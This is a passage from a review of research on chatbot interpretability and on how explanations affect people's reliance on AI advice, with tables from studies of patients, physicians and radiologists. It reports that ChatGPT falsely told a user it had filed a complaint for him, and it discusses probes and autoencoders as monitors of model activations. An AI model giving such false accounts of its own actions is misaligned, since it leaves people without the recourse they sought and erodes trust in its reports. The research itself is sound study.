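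Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four versions that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in the readings either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart, but the reading gave several invented names. Some unsupported statements may still describe the model correctly, because a model can have a plan that does not appear in the text, such as rhyming with "rabbit". The readings also carried a good deal of real information. A language model that saw only the reading picked the true continuation of the text from ten options more than 96% of the time.

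The training signal helps explain how a reading can be both informative and false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a nurse in Leeds" whenever a patient asked about steroids. The reconstructor could learn what that phrase stood for and rebuild the activation accurately, even though no nurse was involved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that accurate reconstruction shows the text identifies the activation, not that it describes it truly. The paper compares this to the problem with written reasoning, where people also treat text that accompanies a process as a report on it.

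Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect training to remove false statements, because deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. In their runs, however, the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported statements became more common as the reconstruction improved.

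A developer can check an invented quotation against the conversation in seconds, but a false statement about what the model suspects or intends is harder to catch because the conversation doesn't contain the answer. If a reading suggested that a counselling model took the user's suicidal remarks for a test, the developer would need to edit that statement, steer the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether the reply changed.

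### Access, cost and the limits of steering

All these methods need the model's weights. Outside researchers can use them on open models such as Qwen and Llama, but only the company that runs a closed model can use them on it. Ding and colleagues could test GPT-6 through its programming interface, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure its position on an Assistant Axis.

A probe takes far less computation than a natural language autoencoder. It needs one multiplication for each number in the activation, so a company could run it on every turn of every conversation. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so it suits investigating a few suspicious conversations but not monitoring all of them.

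Steering supplies the causal evidence that a reading lacks, but it is imprecise. When pushed strongly away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the question. TalkTuner's steering assumes that attributes are independent, so a push towards "older" could also change what the model infers about income. A large enough push in many directions will change a reply somehow, so researchers need to compare the effect of steering with that of an equally large push in a random direction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in the odd-number test.

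If a company offered a hospital a display of what its chatbot infers about each patient, the hospital could reasonably ask for both the probe's accuracy and those steering results, for every attribute shown and every language its patients speak.

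## What explanations do for the people who read them

Only experiments with people can show whether a display of what a chatbot infers about its users helps them decide whether to follow its advice. Even if the display is accurate, a hospital patient who learns from it that the chatbot has inferred that she is 70 still has to make that decision.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's replies when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Both count as good decisions in the invented figures below, which are for a user who receives 100 replies from a health chatbot, half of them wrong.

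| Display | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 |
| Informative explanation | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 |

With the persuasive explanation, users make ten more good decisions when the reply is right and ten fewer when it is wrong. A designer who looked only at how often users accepted right replies would rate both explanations equally.

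If the chatbot were right 90 times in 100, the persuasive explanation would raise the number of good decisions from 58 to 74, because it would then make sense to accept nearly every reply. But the user would also accept eight of the ten wrong replies instead of six, and a single wrong reply about an overdose could do enough harm to outweigh the improvement.

### Explanations and source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much they relied on ChatGPT.

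The researchers then tested these features on 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links. Here, an explanation meant details supporting the answer, whether or not they reflected how a model had reached it.

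| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

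Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who removed the contradiction from such an explanation without correcting the answer would remove a useful clue that the answer was wrong.

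The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so worse sources might not have helped. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not, though people who open links may be more careful anyway.

### Judging answers from written reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation on problems that readers could follow but probably not solve. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

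| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures are consistent with this for one-sided arguments, but the full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point drop could easily be chance.

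Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A second model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first had answered, so they could not have influenced the answer, whereas the reasoning might have. Asking users which explanation best shows how a system works would therefore have wrongly favoured the one-sided arguments.

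Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in written reasoning to see whether people would notice them. They showed each of 800 people a picture and description of one social situation, along with a model's reasoning about it and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

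Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning. Missing steps were the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning from six models. In a health conversation, the missing step might be a warning not to stop taking prednisolone suddenly. Real users would probably notice fewer errors than these participants because they aren't asked to look for them.

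Participants also reported errors more often when the reasoning used hedges such as "might" (50.4% of cases) than when it sounded confident (40.5%).

The more participants agreed with a verdict, the less likely they were to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). People may examine reasoning less carefully when they like its conclusion, but noticing an error may also make them agree less. A further breakdown complicates the first explanation. Participants reported 31% of the missing steps when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and 48% when it did not, but false reports of errors in sound reasoning also rose, from 4% to 27%. Subtracting the false reports leaves 27 percentage points for matching verdicts and 21 for the others. Disagreement seems to have made people more likely to report an error, but no better at spotting missing steps.

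### A chatbot's "thinking" in self-help conversations

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to bring a chatbot two problems of their own, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. Two of the three groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot made a suggestion. The panel showed one group that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and non-judgemental, and showed the other that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge. The third group saw no panel. The researchers generated the suggestions for all three groups with the same prompt, so the panel did not affect the advice.

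| Average rating | Empathy panel | Expertise panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no panel, the empathy panel significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, overall empathy and warmth. The expertise panel significantly raised understanding and trust. Neither significantly changed perceived competence, although some participants who saw the expertise panel called the chatbot competent in their written comments.

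One participant wrote that the displayed thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the panel had no bearing on what the suggestion was based on. But some people found the empathy panel patronising or fake, and others were disappointed when plain advice followed it.

The study measured impressions of a short exchange, and people's behaviour can differ from the trust they report. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for asking questions about research papers, matches each claim in an answer to its evidence. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered their stated trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

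### Users in acute distress

These experiments did not focus on people in crisis. Pendse and colleagues argue that people in crisis need a higher standard of interpretability than other users, citing research suggesting that distressed people have more trouble taking in and reflecting on new information and are more likely to jump to conclusions. Many people also start using a chatbot for something like programming and later turn to it in a crisis, without the introduction a therapist would give. Pendse and colleagues cite an interview study in which one person described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

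Their worry that extra information can make a reply seem more authoritative is consistent with experiments on other users. Explanations made people agree more with Theta's wrong answers, and a panel containing a claim of expertise raised trust even though the advice was the same. The size of these effects in a crisis is unknown.

Pendse and colleagues propose what they call reflective interpretability. Users should be able to make sense of how replies come about, know the limits of the support, and be encouraged to reflect on a reply instead of obeying it. They adapt four practices from mental-health care:

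- Role induction: when a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot explains what it can and cannot do, and asks what kind of support the user wants.
- Advance directives: the user records which signs suggest a crisis, and which people or resources would help.
- Titration, a term for adjusting a drug dose gradually: the chatbot regularly asks what is helping, and can show how another kind of therapy might have approached the conversation.
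- Recourse: the user can report a harmful exchange to a team that investigates it and explains what went wrong.

In one reported case, a man felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions and tried to report it. ChatGPT falsely led him to believe it had filed a report for him, and OpenAI's support team sent him standard replies. A fuller explanation of the model's reasoning would not have given him a working complaints process.

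This proposed system has not been tested. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that extra steps could put off people who value how easy chatbots are to use. They also warn that users might feel manipulated if they read in the model's reasoning that its next step is to change their beliefs. They suggest using existing questionnaires to check whether the new features increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to use the support.

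Those questionnaires could miss the risk that a statement about the chatbot's role makes wrong advice more convincing, especially if it emphasizes the chatbot's strengths. Such a statement resembles the panels that Cox and colleagues tested. A trial would also need to count how often users accept wrong advice, using simulated situations where nobody would be harmed.

### Checking the "under 1%" figure

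Pendse and colleagues also say that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability test whether people can interpret a model's outputs. The figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database, then narrowed these to 253 by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They reviewed the 253 by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, included a human study.

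Suh and colleagues did not review the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms also leave out "user study", a very common name for this kind of research, so the search would have missed any paper whose title and abstract used only that phrase. The 0.7% is better read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. However, they also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Human testing is uncommon, but "under 1%" probably exaggerates how rare it is.

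Suh and colleagues' figure includes any human study of an explanation method, not just tests of understanding. Many of these studies only asked people whether they found the method explainable. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Studies of dialogue systems can also be very small. CoDial's had three raters, and TalkTuner's had 19 participants.

### Clinicians and developers

Clinicians can check an explanation against their own knowledge, so an explanation that misleads a patient might help a clinician. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer to each question with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that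 answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers measured appropriate reliance by how often physicians who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often physicians who were right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

| Behaviour | A passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to |
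|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When passages seemed to support the advice, physicians were more likely to accept good advice but much less likely to resist bad advice. The second row rests on only 48 decisions. The study also did not control which passages seemed supportive, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. Because the study had no group without citations, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from them.

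Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

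Spitzer and colleagues say the explanations helped radiologists identify errors, but other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right more often when it gave step-by-step explanations (80% of cases versus 75%). When the analysis included only cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the explanations had no significant effect, though this restriction also removed cases where the AI's help could have mattered most. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the brief output (30.6%). With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time.

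Earlier experiments also give reason for caution. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In one, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the other, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses even when the explanations contained errors. All these clinicians were making diagnoses or answering medical questions themselves. Overseeing a chatbot while it talks to a patient is a different task, and there is no evidence on whether explanations help with it.

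There is even less evidence on developers. The closest study is *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in which people tried to find errors in long reasoning texts. They complained that the texts were repetitive and hard to follow when the model backtracked, and some searched the web to check individual steps. A developer might find a wrong value in a dialogue state much faster, but this needs testing too. Researchers could plant the same fault in several copies of a dialogue system, give some developers the states and others only the transcripts, and compare how many of their repairs work in new conversations.
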